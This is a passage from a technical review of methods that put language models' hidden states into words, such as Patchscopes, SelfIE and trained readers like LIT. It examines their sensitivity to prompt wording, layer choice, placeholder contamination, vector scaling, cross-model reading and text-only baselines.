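Open requests come closest to the original promise of putting a hidden state into words. SelfIE uses a request for a summary, and *Superscopes* (2025), which amplifies states before inserting them, uses "The meaning of X is:". *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) uses a question about the meaning of the placeholder and starts the reply with `The meaning of [placeholder] is "`. The model writes until it closes the quotation, which probably favours a short definition over a long answer.

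Without such an end, models tend to keep writing. Chen and colleagues give the example of a state that reads as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The state may represent all of this, or only the mountain, with the model adding a common remark after the name. Unlike with the other formats, the researcher can't tell in advance which words of a summary are supposed to be the answer, and the later words depend on the earlier ones as well as on the state.

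Some target prompts fall between an open request and a relation prompt. To find states that represent a particular fact, Chen and colleagues replaced the summary with "Sure, the [category] mentioned in the message is:", where [category] is the kind of answer they were looking for. This makes the reading shorter and easier to check. It also presupposes that the message mentions something of that category, and a fluent model will usually name something whether or not it does.

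*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes Concept Lens, which uses open generation only to produce candidate descriptions. A separate step scores each candidate by how well it agrees with the source state, regardless of how likely a model was to write it, so a stock phrase gets no advantage from being common. The method still depends on how the score measures agreement, and it can't choose a good description that isn't among the candidates.

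### Rewording the same request

If a reading reflects what is in the state, two prompts with the same meaning should give the same answer. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on six of the relations from the attribute experiments. They compared a Patchscope with LIT, a trained reader that receives the states of all source tokens. Both read states from layer 15. For each relation, they used the usual prompt and four paraphrases written by another language model, for example "The monetary unit of x" for "The official currency of x".

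On average, the paraphrases lowered accuracy by 0.014 for Patchscopes and by 0.044 for LIT, on a scale where 1 means every answer is right. Accuracy on some individual relations changed far more. For the country a food comes from, it dropped by as much as 60% when the prompt changed from "The birthplace of origin for x" to "The birthplace of x". This must be a relative drop, because neither method got more than 45% right on that relation in the main experiments. The two prompts differ by little more than the words "of origin", which most readers would consider redundant.

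Li and colleagues print the outputs for one source text, a fragment about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. The correct currency is the New Zealand dollar.

| Target prompt | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| "The official currency of x" | Dirham of the United Arab Emirates | New Zealand fifty-cent coin |
| "The monetary unit of x" | Peso, then the US dollar | New Zealand dollar |
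| "The legal tender of x" | A quiz question about countries and designs | New Zealand fifty-cent coin |
| "The national currency of x" | Peso, with the central bank of the Philippines | New Zealand fifty-cent coin |
| "What is the official currency? x" | Dominican peso | New Zealand dollar |

Most of the outputs in the Patchscopes column are about money, a topic that comes from the target prompt. None of them mentions New Zealand, the only thing the hidden state had to supply. Each output is fluent, so a researcher who saw only one might well believe that the model confuses New Zealand with the Philippines. Comparing the outputs from several wordings reveals the error even to someone who doesn't know the right answer, because a state can hardly represent both the Emirates and the Dominican Republic.

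One possible cause of this sensitivity to the prompt is the insertion itself. A foreign state can push the reading model into conditions unlike those of its training, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, names as a key limitation of Patchscopes. Small differences in the prompt may have large effects in such conditions.

LIT's answers keep the same country under all five wordings, but three name the coin and two name the currency. The source text mentions the coin, so the first three repeat the text, while the other two answer the question. The three coin answers agree with each other and are wrong, so agreement between wordings does not prove that an answer is correct.

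Some of the paraphrases differ in structure as well as wording, which weakens the criticism somewhat. In "The official currency of x", the state takes the place of a country's name inside the phrase. In "What is the official currency? x", it follows a complete question, and the model has to infer how the two are related. Some of the change in accuracy may therefore come from structure rather than wording. A user of the method still has much the same problem, because the output doesn't show which structure suits a given state.

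### Why a small average can hide large changes

Rewording reduced Patchscopes' average accuracy by about a third as much as LIT's, but Patchscopes may have had far fewer correct answers to lose. In another test by Li and colleagues, which inserted states from layer 15 at the start of the target pass, Patchscopes got between 6% and 16% right on the six relations (mean about 9.5%), and LIT got between 30% and 83% (mean about 61%). If the rewording test began at similar levels, Patchscopes lost about 15% of its correct answers and LIT about 7%.

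Low accuracy also limits how far a score can fall. A relation with an accuracy of 0.06 can lose at most 0.06, however badly a new wording works. Gains on other relations can then cancel much of the loss in the average.

Even for a single relation, accuracy can hide large changes in the readings. Suppose a reader gets 10 of 100 states right with one prompt and 9 with another, so accuracy drops by 0.01. If none of the 9 are among the first 10, then 19 answers have switched between right and wrong. The other 81 are wrong both times, so they don't change the score, even if every one names a different country after the rewording. For example, all five Patchscopes readings for New Zealand are wrong, so the measured effect of rewording is zero, although their content changed completely.

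Accuracy is a poor measure of stability for a method that is usually wrong. A better measure would be the share of hidden states that get the same answer under two wordings of the target prompt, reported together with accuracy.

### Suggesting an answer in the prompt

Li and colleagues also tried prompts that suggest a wrong answer, drawn at random from the other possible answers for that relation. One version is tentative: "I think the official currency is the", followed by a wrong currency and "but I'm not sure". The other states that it must be that currency. Accuracy fell further than with the paraphrases, especially for LIT.

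With the New Zealand text and the tentative prompt, LIT answered that the currency is the New Zealand dollar, "not the Forint". With the insistent prompt, which suggested the shekel, it answered that the currency is "indeed the Shekel", although the inserted states were the same. Li and colleagues found that LIT was more likely to reject a wrong suggestion about a well-known subject such as the United States than about a less common one such as Ukraine. They attribute this behaviour to the base model's training on chats, where users often propose answers. Patchscopes mostly gave wrong answers with both prompts, but not necessarily the suggested one.

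These tests are relevant to many questions that researchers would like to ask about hidden states. Asking whether a model is hiding something already suggests an answer. A forced choice also contains suggestions, but it names both answers, and asking in both orders balances them. An open-ended request avoids the suggestion, but the resulting reading is harder to score.

### When the question hides the answer

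A badly chosen question can also cause a reader to miss information that is plainly present in the hidden states. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) investigates whether a model's answer is fixed before the model writes out its reasoning. It uses an Activation Oracle, a type of trained reader introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The researchers first ran a positive control, testing the reader on states where the answer should be easy to find. They inserted states from the passage in which the model had already stated its answer.

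When asked "What answer is this model going to give?", the reader found the answer in only 2 of 16 cases. It had found 3 of 16 with a single state and 3 of 16 with a majority vote over five tokens. When the researchers kept the states the same and changed the question to "What is the model recommending?", it was right in 7 of 16 cases, still short of the standard of roughly 10 of 16 that they had set in advance. A closed question that named the possible answers did pass the control.

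With only sixteen cases, the difference between two and seven could partly be luck. The open questions' failure is harder to dismiss, because it persisted across several ways of inserting the states. The researchers suspect that the reader's training contained many yes-or-no questions and few that ask for a prediction. Someone who had used only the original question would have concluded that the states don't reveal the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* therefore recommends running a separate positive control for each wording before interpreting a negative result.

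### Choosing a target prompt

There is little general advice on which prompt to use. Hussein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had no design guidelines that hold across tasks and that complicated prompts might require testing many configurations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left to future work the questions of how to find the best use of a prompt automatically and whether prompts with examples work better than instructions.

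Optimising a prompt requires a score. Future Lens could score its soft prompts against the model's own later tokens, but there is no such standard for a description of an arbitrary state. If researchers try many wordings and keep the one whose readings look most sensible, they may be selecting the prompt that makes the reading model guess best. It is safer to choose the wording on states whose content they know and then test it on other states, as with a probe.

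Several later projects keep the prompt's wording fixed and change another part of the procedure. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* uses a fixed question about meaning and trains a small adapter to transform the state before it is inserted, which replaces the identity function $f$ in the formal definition with a learned one. *Superscopes* amplifies the state. Such changes may make a given prompt work more often, but researchers still have to choose what to ask.

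A target prompt may ask a question that the hidden state cannot answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) criticises a widely used training set for trained readers because many of its questions concern details of a complicated prompt that are hard to recover from the hidden states, and training on them may reward guessing. The researchers instead split a model's written reasoning in two and had a language model write questions about the second part that the states of the first part could plausibly answer. Unanswerable questions are also a problem for an untrained reader, which has no reliable way to decline them. Given a prompt such as "The largest city in x", the reading model will usually name a city even when the state contains no information about a country.

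## Where the state is inserted and which model reads it

After writing a target prompt, a researcher has to choose a source layer and a target layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, which gives 784 possible pairs for a single token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried all of them in their attribute experiments, with prompts such as "The largest city in x". They drew a heatmap for each relation, with each cell showing the success rate for one pair of layers.

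The heatmaps avoid a problem with the overall accuracies, which count an answer as right if any target layer produced it. That scoring gives the reading model many attempts. If each of 32 attempts had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 81% of the time:

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

Real attempts aren't independent, because neighbouring layers often give similar outputs, but the effect may still be large. Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. It averaged 38% over source layers 1 to 15 when a success at any target layer counted. With a single source layer and a single target layer, it got about 10%. The two tests also used different source layers, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole gap.

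### Early and late layers

Attribute readings succeeded most often when both layers were early to middle, and less often when either was late. The researchers measured this pattern, but their explanation of it is an interpretation.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that extraction gets worse in late source layers because the state shifts towards representing the next token. A late state at "States" may mostly represent the word that follows, which makes the country's largest city harder to extract. They cite a consistent finding by Hernandez and colleagues that a linear method for extracting the same kind of attribute does not get worse in late layers when the attribute is the next token.

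Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the late states still contain the information and that a more expressive function $f$ could recover it. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* offers some support, though its result isn't specifically about late layers. It uses questions with an unstated middle step, such as the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*, where the middle step is Plato. The middle step appeared in readings from a broader range of layers with a trained adapter than with plain insertion.

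Early source layers aren't always better. A repetition prompt meant to recover the next token works well with late states. In the TextWorld experiment, readings of an object's condition also improved with later source layers. The condition depends on the whole story, so the model may need more layers to compute it than to identify a country.

The evidence is more consistent for the target layer. Chen and colleagues varied this layer in the TextWorld experiment and found that insertion before layer 20 generally gave higher accuracy. They suggest that after a late insertion, the information can't reach the last token from the placeholders in time to affect the answer.

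Having too few remaining layers could also lower the success rate when the placeholder is the last token. By layer 20, attention has brought information from the words "largest city" to the position of "x", but the insertion overwrites it. The remaining layers have to retrieve that information again and then compute the answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead attribute the low success of late target layers to traces of the placeholder that remain in the layers below. Those traces can only affect words after the first word of the answer, whereas a shortage of layers would affect the first word too. The paper's scoring accepts the answer anywhere in the first 20 tokens, so the heatmaps can't distinguish these causes.

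### Processing a state twice

If the target layer is lower than the source layer, the state goes through some layers a second time. For example, a state from layer 20 inserted at layer 3 passes through layers 4 to 20 again. The reading model may then compute something that the inspected model never computed in its original run, even if the two are the same model.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this to correct errors in two-step questions, such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They chose 46 questions for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. When asked the whole question, the model answered only 9 correctly. They then took the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". With the inserted state, the model answered 23 correctly.

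The comparison favors the insertion, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers worked, while the ordinary run had one attempt. Still, the model answered at least 14 questions correctly only after the insertion. Inserting at layers 6 to 16 worked best, from almost any source layer, and pairs did better on average when the target layer was no higher than the source layer.

This method was meant to improve answers, but it also affects how the readings should be interpreted. Anyone who took these 14 or more readings as evidence of what happened in the original run would conclude that the model had already found the CEO, even though its answer in that run was wrong. Inserting a state at its own layer avoids a second pass through the same layers, although the later layers can still add information.

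### Placeholder contamination

Insertion at the state's own layer has a different problem. Each new token of the answer attends to the earlier positions in every layer. The attention in layer $\ell$ uses the states that layer $\ell-1$ produced. What it finds at the placeholder's position therefore depends on the target layer $\ell^*$:

$$\begin{cases} \text{the placeholder's own state} & \text{if } \ell \le \ell^* \\ \text{the inserted state, as processed so far} & \text{if } \ell > \ell^* \end{cases}$$

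Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the resulting interference placeholder contamination. Their clearest example is "Paris Hilton" in Vicuna 13B. They read its hidden states with the prompt of names and descriptions, inserting each state at the layer it came from. The early layers give readings about pasta and hotels, and layers 5 and 6 give "Socialite and television personality". With the state from layer 7, the model writes "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and with the state from layer 10, it writes "x is a placeholder".

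Vicuna 13B has 40 layers. When the state from "Hilton" goes in at layer 7, only seven layers attend to the original "x", and the other 33 have access to the inserted state. The description still follows the "x", which seems surprising given how few layers attend to it. But the model predicts only one token directly from the placeholder's position, and that token is just a colon, because the prompt puts a colon after every name. The words of the description come later and depend on attention to that position, which in the lowest layers still holds only the letter x.

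The effect varies between names. Vicuna still reads "Queen Victoria" correctly at layer 10, the last one shown. At the same layer, it reads "James Bond" as "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series", which mixes the placeholder with the inserted state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues mark none of their Pythia 12B examples as contaminated, and they don't know why some models might be more susceptible.

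The researchers also suggest contamination as a possible reason why the Vicuna models' descriptions became less similar to Wikipedia's after layer 5. But the source and target layers were always the same in that experiment, so a change in the source states could also have caused the decline. The wording of the readings favours contamination, since a state that had merely shifted towards the next token would be unlikely to make the model write about placeholders. However, these are selected examples, and the researchers left measuring how common the effect is to later work. One could test the contamination explanation by taking the state from layer 6, where the description of Paris Hilton is correct, and changing only the target layer.

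Inserting a state at layers 7 to 10 isn't always harmful, even in the same model, since those layers are within the best range for the two-step questions. In those questions, the inserted state replaced an ordinary word such as "of" and the answer was a short name, so contamination was less likely to show.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to insert the vector early. At layer 0, it replaces the placeholder's embedding, so no layer processes the original token. SelfIE inserts at layer 3, so the placeholder contaminates only the lowest layers. Less contamination could explain why early target layers give better results, but the larger number of layers remaining after insertion could explain it equally well.

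A state from the middle of the model may not have the format that the first layers expect. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* gives mixed evidence on how much this matters. For each of four Qwen 2.5 models, the researchers trained one adapter on vectors from the middle half of the layers, without giving it the layer each vector came from. The adapter worked across these layers, so their formats must have a lot in common. But when the researchers inserted the vectors at layer 0 without a trained adapter, the correct topic was among the 100 closest matches to the output less than 2% of the time. Contamination can't explain this low rate, because no trace of the placeholder was left.

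SelfIE's five placeholders may help in another way. Attention divides a total weight of 1 among the available positions. If $n$ placeholders hold the same state and each gets the score $s$, their combined weight is

$$w = \frac{n e^{s}}{n e^{s} + Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the corresponding terms for all other positions. If one copy would get 10% of the weight, five would get about 36%. This ignores the effect of their different positions. Below the target layer, repetition increases the weight of the original placeholders in the same way, so it makes sense only together with early insertion. Chen and colleagues tested the effects of the target layer and the model's size, but not of the number of placeholders.

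Ghandeharioun and colleagues propose trying other placeholder tokens. A different token might interfere less, but it might also make the interference harder to notice. The letter x often stands for a variable, so its interference could produce a description of a variable, which is obviously wrong for Paris Hilton. If the placeholder were a person's name, the interference could produce a believable description of the wrong person.

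Another suggestion is to insert states at several positions or layers at once. Overwriting the placeholder in every layer would remove its traces. However, if the same vector went into every layer, the placeholder's position could no longer take in anything from the target prompt. Using the matching source state for each layer would avoid this, but then the answer would describe a series of states, and the researcher couldn't tell which one supplied a given word.

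### The size of the inserted vector

One can also multiply a state by a number before inserting it, so that $f(h) = \alpha h$. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, tried this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break hidden states into many directions, called features, each of which ideally represents one concept. They inserted a feature's direction, multiplied by $\alpha$, at the "X" of a prompt like "What does X mean?". According to *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, they found that different vectors need different scales and that most give accurate answers only within a narrow range, though the answers outside it are still fluent.

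The same work gives the example of a feature that responds to computer code for handling events, such as a click on a button. Without training, the description was "a small hill or mound of earth" at a scale of 1, a device that detects events at a scale of 2, and a formal meeting at a scale of 3. The researchers had a model write texts to match each description, and 0%, 17% and 3% of the texts activated the feature. With a trained adapter, all three scales gave a description of event-handling code, and 98% to 100% of the matching texts activated the feature. The researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example, but say it isn't unique.

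Scale probably matters because later layers add to the inserted vector. After the next layer, the placeholder's state is

$$\alpha h + a + m$$

where $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward network. Most current models normalise a state before either of them uses it, which removes the factor $\alpha$. The contributions therefore stay about the same size however large $\alpha h$ is. If $\alpha$ is small, they soon outweigh the inserted vector. If it is very large, they hardly change it, and the vector may stay in a form that the later layers can't use.

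Multiplying a vector strengthens all its features equally, so a weak feature stays just as weak compared with the others. Only the size of the whole vector relative to the later additions changes. This raises a question about the explanation in *Superscopes* that multiplication strengthens features too weak to register in the model.

Multiplying the state before inserting it can change the reading sharply. For "Alexander the Great", the unscaled state from layer 4 led to "Barack Obama: 44th President", while the same state multiplied by 3 led to "Ancient Greek king". Without scaling, the correct reading first appeared at layer 6. Scaling also helped explain the output of single feed-forward networks, which unscaled insertion almost never does. For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", a factor of 3 gave "Chemical Compound", 9 gave "Rock band" and 12 gave "Band from California". But these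 are famous names, so a researcher can easily recognise the right answer. The larger comparison also tried several factors for the scaled method and only one for the unscaled method.

When the state is unknown, the researcher has to choose the scale without knowing the right answer. *Self-explaining SAE features* tests self-similarity for this purpose, which compares the inserted feature with the layer-16 state at the last token of the prompt. A high value means much of the feature's direction has reached the position where the answer begins. But self-similarity keeps rising beyond the best scale, even after the explanations have become generic, so the highest value doesn't identify the best scale. Self-similarity is more useful for identifying features that may be hard to explain with this method, because those whose self-similarity never gets high often are.

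A single scale for all vectors doesn't solve the problem either. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* compares several functions $f$ by their loss on held-out feature descriptions, where lower is better. Inserting the vectors unchanged gave a loss of 4.83, and multiplying them all by one learned factor $\alpha$ reduced it only to 4.54. Adding a learned vector $b$, so that $f(h) = \alpha h + b$, reduced it to 1.79. Part of this improvement is stylistic, since $b$ alone makes the model write generic descriptions like those in the training data. Even with the learned functions, the researchers tried six scales for each vector in their main comparisons and chose among the results.

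### A larger model from the same family

A small model may be too limited to describe its own states well, so one might give them to a larger model. The two models' states can differ in length, and even if they don't, the same numbers needn't have the same meaning. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore learned an affine map for each pair of layers, in the same way as for their version of the tuned lens. If $h_s$ is the inspected model's state for a text $s$, and $g_s$ is the reading model's state for the same text, the map minimises

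$$\sum_s \lVert A h_s + b - g_s \rVert^2$$

One experiment used the repetition prompt to read hidden states from Vicuna 7B with Vicuna 13B, and from a smaller Pythia model with Pythia 12B. At the best combinations of layers, the top token was correct about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. Inserting the state at an early layer of the larger model seemed to work best. Inserting it at a depth similar to the one it came from also worked well, which suggests that models of one family process text in a similar order.

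The map itself influences the reading, because it is trained to produce the state that the larger model would have had. Two models of the same family often predict the same next word, so a correct prediction doesn't show much about where they differ, which is often what a researcher wants to find.

With the prompt of names and descriptions, Vicuna 13B generally described the states of Vicuna 7B better than Vicuna 7B did, for both popular and rare entities. The measure was again similarity to Wikipedia, so a reading model could also score higher by knowing more. Using a larger reader helped less for Pythia, where the smaller model already gave better descriptions than the larger one.

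### A model from another family

Li and colleagues tested a harder case, in which Ministral 8B reads states from Llama 3.1 8B. For Patchscopes, they learned an affine map between the models. For LIT, the trained reader, they trained Ministral directly on Llama's states. They inserted the layer 15 states at the start of the target pass. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six relations, with Llama reading its own states for comparison.

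| Relation | Patchscopes, read by Llama | Patchscopes, read by Ministral | LIT, read by Llama | LIT, read by Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 9 | 13 | 79 | 0 |
| Country a food comes from | 11 | 0 | 45 | 8 |
| Athlete's position | 11 | 1 | 66 | 5 |
| Athlete's sport | 22 | 14 | 84 | 20 |
| Company behind a product | 14 | 14 | 67 | 5 |
| Constellation of a star | 4 | 8 | 41 | 8 |
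| Average | 12 | 8 | 64 | 8 |

The Patchscopes columns are weak evidence about the effect of changing the model, because accuracy was already low when Llama read its own states. A difference of a few points could be noise, since Li and colleagues report 14% for products in this table and 7% in another for what appear to be the same settings.

The drop for LIT, from 64% to 8%, is much clearer. Ministral's general reading ability doesn't explain it, since a LIT reader built on Ministral got 61% right on Ministral's own states, averaged over source layers 1 to 15. The reader that scored 8% had also been trained on Llama's states. Even the 20% for sports may come from guessing, because there are few common sports and a guess is often right.

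This test covered one pair of models, in one direction and with one pair of layers, so it doesn't rule out reading across families. The two models split text into tokens differently, which makes their states harder to match, and another kind of map or more training might help. But the result is consistent with a broader finding in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model's ability to explain features, its own or another model's, correlates with how similar the two models are.

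## What the second run contributes by itself

Ministral got most questions about Llama's hidden states wrong. A reading model that answers correctly can also mislead, if it would have given the same answers with little help from the hidden state. For example, when a reading of "The Space Needle" contains the word "Seattle", that word is evidence about the hidden state only if the target pass didn't supply it. The target pass can supply words through recall, elaboration or following the target prompt.

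Recall starts from a name. The state only has to pick out the Space Needle, and the reading model adds "Seattle" from its weights.

A reading model also elaborates on words it has just written, because each new token becomes part of the text it is continuing. In one example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the hidden state comes from layer 1 of Pythia 12B, at the last token of "Titanic", which is just "c". The model writes "loud: Apple's cloud-based storage service". The state probably supplied only the letter. The model completed it to "cloud" and then naturally continued with a description of a cloud service. Vicuna similarly turns an early state from "Queen Victoria" into "Victoria's Secret" and goes on to describe a lingerie company.

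The target prompt makes some answers likely before any state goes in. "The favorite sport of x" prompts for a sport, and a model with no information about x can still be right fairly often by naming a popular one, especially if the scoring allows many attempts. A prompt can also lead to a wrong answer by suggesting it, as when a trained reader answered that New Zealand uses the shekel after the prompt named that currency.

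Recalled facts still depend on the hidden state. If a researcher inserts the state for the Eiffel Tower instead, recall should produce Paris, while a guess based on the target prompt should stay the same. When the reading model elaborates, the state may determine the first word but have little effect on the rest. So even if a reading changes when the state changes, much of its content may have come from the reading model.

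### A question the source run never received

Ghandeharioun and colleagues deliberately used the computation in the target pass to raise Vicuna 13B's success rate on two-step questions from 19.57% to 50%, counting a question as a success if any pair of layers worked. In the setup they describe, the model processes "the company that created Visual Basic Script" without access to the words "The current CEO of". The state at the end of the company description may represent Microsoft, and perhaps some facts about Microsoft, but the request for a CEO comes only from the target prompt. The target pass therefore has to retrieve the name, or at least pick it out from whatever else the state holds.

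The experiment is small and narrow. Chaining pairs of facts gave 1,104 questions, but Vicuna could answer both steps separately for only 46 of them. Thirty-three of those 46 start with the country a food comes from and then ask for the country's capital, largest city, language or currency.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also report 35.71% for a prompt that begins with "Let's think step by step." This can't be a score out of 46, since 16 correct answers would be 34.78% and 17 would be 36.96%. It matches 15 out of 42, but the paper mentions no other set of questions, so it's unclear what this baseline was measured on. The model also had only 20 tokens for its answer, which leaves hardly any room to think step by step. None of this affects the main comparison, in which the same model answered more questions after an insertion that gave it no new facts.

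The attribute test, with prompts such as "The largest city in x", allows the same kind of computation. The test included only facts that GPT-J could produce from plain text, so a text prompt with the subject's name would score 100%. The readings' lower scores measure how often the transfer preserved the subject's identity in a form that the target pass could use.

### Questions the source text already answers

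Li and colleagues call information about a model privileged if it can be obtained from the model's internal states but not through black-box methods such as prompting. They take the idea from philosophy, where knowledge of an agent's state is privileged if it isn't directly observable. By this standard, reading "New Zealand" from a model's hidden states as it processes a text about a New Zealand coin reveals nothing privileged, since anyone can look at the text.

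A text-only baseline tests whether the attribute questions require privileged information. The model gets the source text followed by the question, but no hidden state. One source text is "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", and the question asks which country the food comes from. A model that knows about paella can answer from the text alone. The table compares the percentage of correct answers for this baseline, Patchscopes, and LIT, the trained reader that receives the states of all source tokens. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B each read their own states, and a correct answer had to appear within 20 tokens. The percentages for Patchscopes and LIT are averages over source layers 1 to 15.

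| Relation | Llama, text only | Llama, LIT | Llama, Patchscopes | Ministral, text only | Ministral, LIT | Ministral, Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 82 | 79 | 31 | 85 | 77 | 14 |
| Country a food comes from | 58 | 45 | 21 | 45 | 48 | 1 |
| Athlete's position | 59 | 66 | 41 | 57 | 59 | 22 |
| Athlete's sport | 76 | 84 | 73 | 83 | 78 | 61 |
| Company behind a product | 67 | 67 | 32 | 68 | 67 | 47 |
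| Constellation of a star | 43 | 41 | 28 | 67 | 39 | 15 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 38 | 68 | 61 | 27 |

With Llama, the text-only baseline did as well as LIT on average and much better than Patchscopes, even though Patchscopes could succeed at any target layer. LIT was significantly better than the baseline on athletes' positions and sports and significantly worse on foods. Some of LIT's lead may come from having learned in training to answer concisely, since an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it gets to the answer.

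The Patchscopes scores are less reliable than the table suggests. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama experiment with the runs in sequence instead of in parallel, the average rose from 38% to 49%, and the sports score rose from 73% to 86%, above the text-only baseline. They attribute the change to non-determinism, but it is surprisingly large given that the computation should be the same. A gap of ten points between Patchscopes and another method in this study may therefore mean very little.

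LIT never receives the source text, so it can only find out which country or athlete the question is about from the hidden states. Its tie with the baseline is therefore not evidence that it ignores them. We would expect even a perfect reader of the hidden states to tie. LIT and the baseline start from the same model, so the baseline can already draw on everything the inspected model knows about currencies and athletes, and getting that knowledge through the hidden states would give LIT no advantage.

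The result therefore counts against the test more than against the readers. Li and colleagues argue that such questions can show whether a model has removed information about its input, but not whether it has added knowledge of its own. Researchers had used the readers' performance on these questions as evidence that the readers work, and the text-only baseline takes away most of that evidence.

### Rebuilding the text from the hidden states

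A reader without the source text might still answer by recovering the text from the hidden states. Li and colleagues tested whether the states contain enough information for this. They trained models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct each passage from its hidden states at layer 15. They then used these models to reconstruct the source texts of the attribute questions, and gave each reconstruction and its question to an ordinary Llama model that had no access to the states.

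The reconstruction from the states of all tokens was almost perfect, scoring about 95 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which an exact copy gets 100. This isn't surprising, because each token has its own state and every layer adds to what is already there. A reader like LIT, which receives all the states, gets something close to the text itself.

Reconstructing text from a single state is much less accurate, with a BLEU score of 13 at best. One reconstruction model turned the last state of "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The stadium is wrong, but both are football grounds, so a question about the sport could still get the right answer. The last state apparently preserves the kind of sentence and its topic better than the names in it.

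Llama answered an average of 64% of the questions correctly with text reconstructed from all states, the same as LIT, and about 30% with text reconstructed from single states. Patchscopes got 38% when any target layer counted and just under 10% with a single source layer and a single target layer. Li and colleagues write that reconstruction always does better than a reading when both are restricted to layer 15, but their figures contradict this in a few cases. On athletes' positions, for example, LIT got 68% from layer 15, while Llama got 58% from the reconstructed text.

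The experiment shows that a reader could get these scores by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. It doesn't show that LIT or Patchscopes works this way, and for single states the scores differ too much between relations to suggest that reconstruction and Patchscopes do the same thing. For sports, answering from reconstructed text scored at most 49%, against 73% for Patchscopes, though Patchscopes had many more attempts. It may also be hard to say what counts as recovering the text, since a reader that recognises that a state is about New Zealand has recovered the part that matters, even if it can't reproduce the sentence.

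### Facts that only the inspected model has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the inspected model had learned. They created PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 fictitious people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Other language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned only the inspected model on these texts. The source prompt was "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the target prompts were phrases such as "The favorite food of x".

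The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In the shuffled version, the attributes no longer match the names, and Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the invented version, the names and attributes are all made up, and Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and has Zephyrball as his favourite sport.

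With the original version, LIT gave the right country for 72% of the people. The text-only baseline, which had never encountered these people either, got 36% from the names alone, so LIT's score doesn't prove that it reads what the inspected model has learned. With the shuffled version, where names are no longer a clue, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%.

With the invented version, LIT and Patchscopes both scored 0% on all six attributes, but the inspected model had learned most of these facts. When Li and colleagues prompted it with unfinished sentences, such as a person's name followed by "is from", it got 86% of the countries right and between 50% and 92% on each of the other attributes. Llama without the fine-tuning got none right. The pattern was the same with Ministral, where LIT named every country correctly in the original version, 1% of them in the shuffled version and none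 in the invented one.

An incorrect reading can still reveal its source. Li and colleagues rescored the readings from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, this time against the original facts.

| Attribute | LIT, facts the model learned (%) | LIT, original facts (%) | Patchscopes, facts the model learned (%) | Patchscopes, original facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 3 | 94 | 9 | 14 |
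| Food | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Drink | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Music genre | 6 | 49 | 10 | 39 |
| Sport | 8 | 36 | 24 | 41 |
| Board game | 1 | 42 | 27 | 47 |

LIT named the country that fits the person's name in 94% of cases, even though the inspected model had learned a different one. For example, it would answer Pakistan for Mohammad Aziz when the model had learned France. That was higher than the 72% LIT got with the model that had learned the original facts. LIT evidently didn't need the inspected model to have learned that Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan to give that answer.

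Li and colleagues conclude that the reading model answered from its own knowledge, but the answer could instead have come from the hidden state. The inspected model is a fine-tuned Llama, and Llama probably associated the name with Pakistan before the fine-tuning. That association may well survive in the hidden state, especially when the prompt contains only the name. "Pakistan" would then be an accurate reading of something the inspected model still represents. The swapped labels make it very unlikely that LIT reported the newly learned facts, but they don't show whether the old association came from the state or from the reader.

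### A reader that knows more than the inspected model

Invented names avoid this problem, because no model associates Gravos Brixuna with a country until it has been given text about him. Li and colleagues made a larger dataset of 200 invented people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. This time they also trained the reading model on such facts. The table gives averages over the six attributes.

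| Inspected model | Reading model | Patchscopes (%) | LIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the invented facts | Learned none | 0 | 0 |
| Learned the invented facts | Learned them for other people only | 35 | 24 |
| Learned none | Learned the invented facts | 37 | 27 |

The first row comes from the smaller dataset, so the rows aren't fully comparable. The last row is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a reading translates the hidden state. An inspected model that has learned nothing about these people can't have represented their favourite foods. Li and colleagues point out that a faithful reader should have scored zero, but the readers gave the "right" answer in about a third of cases. These readings would look like discoveries about the inspected model to someone who didn't know how the models had been trained.

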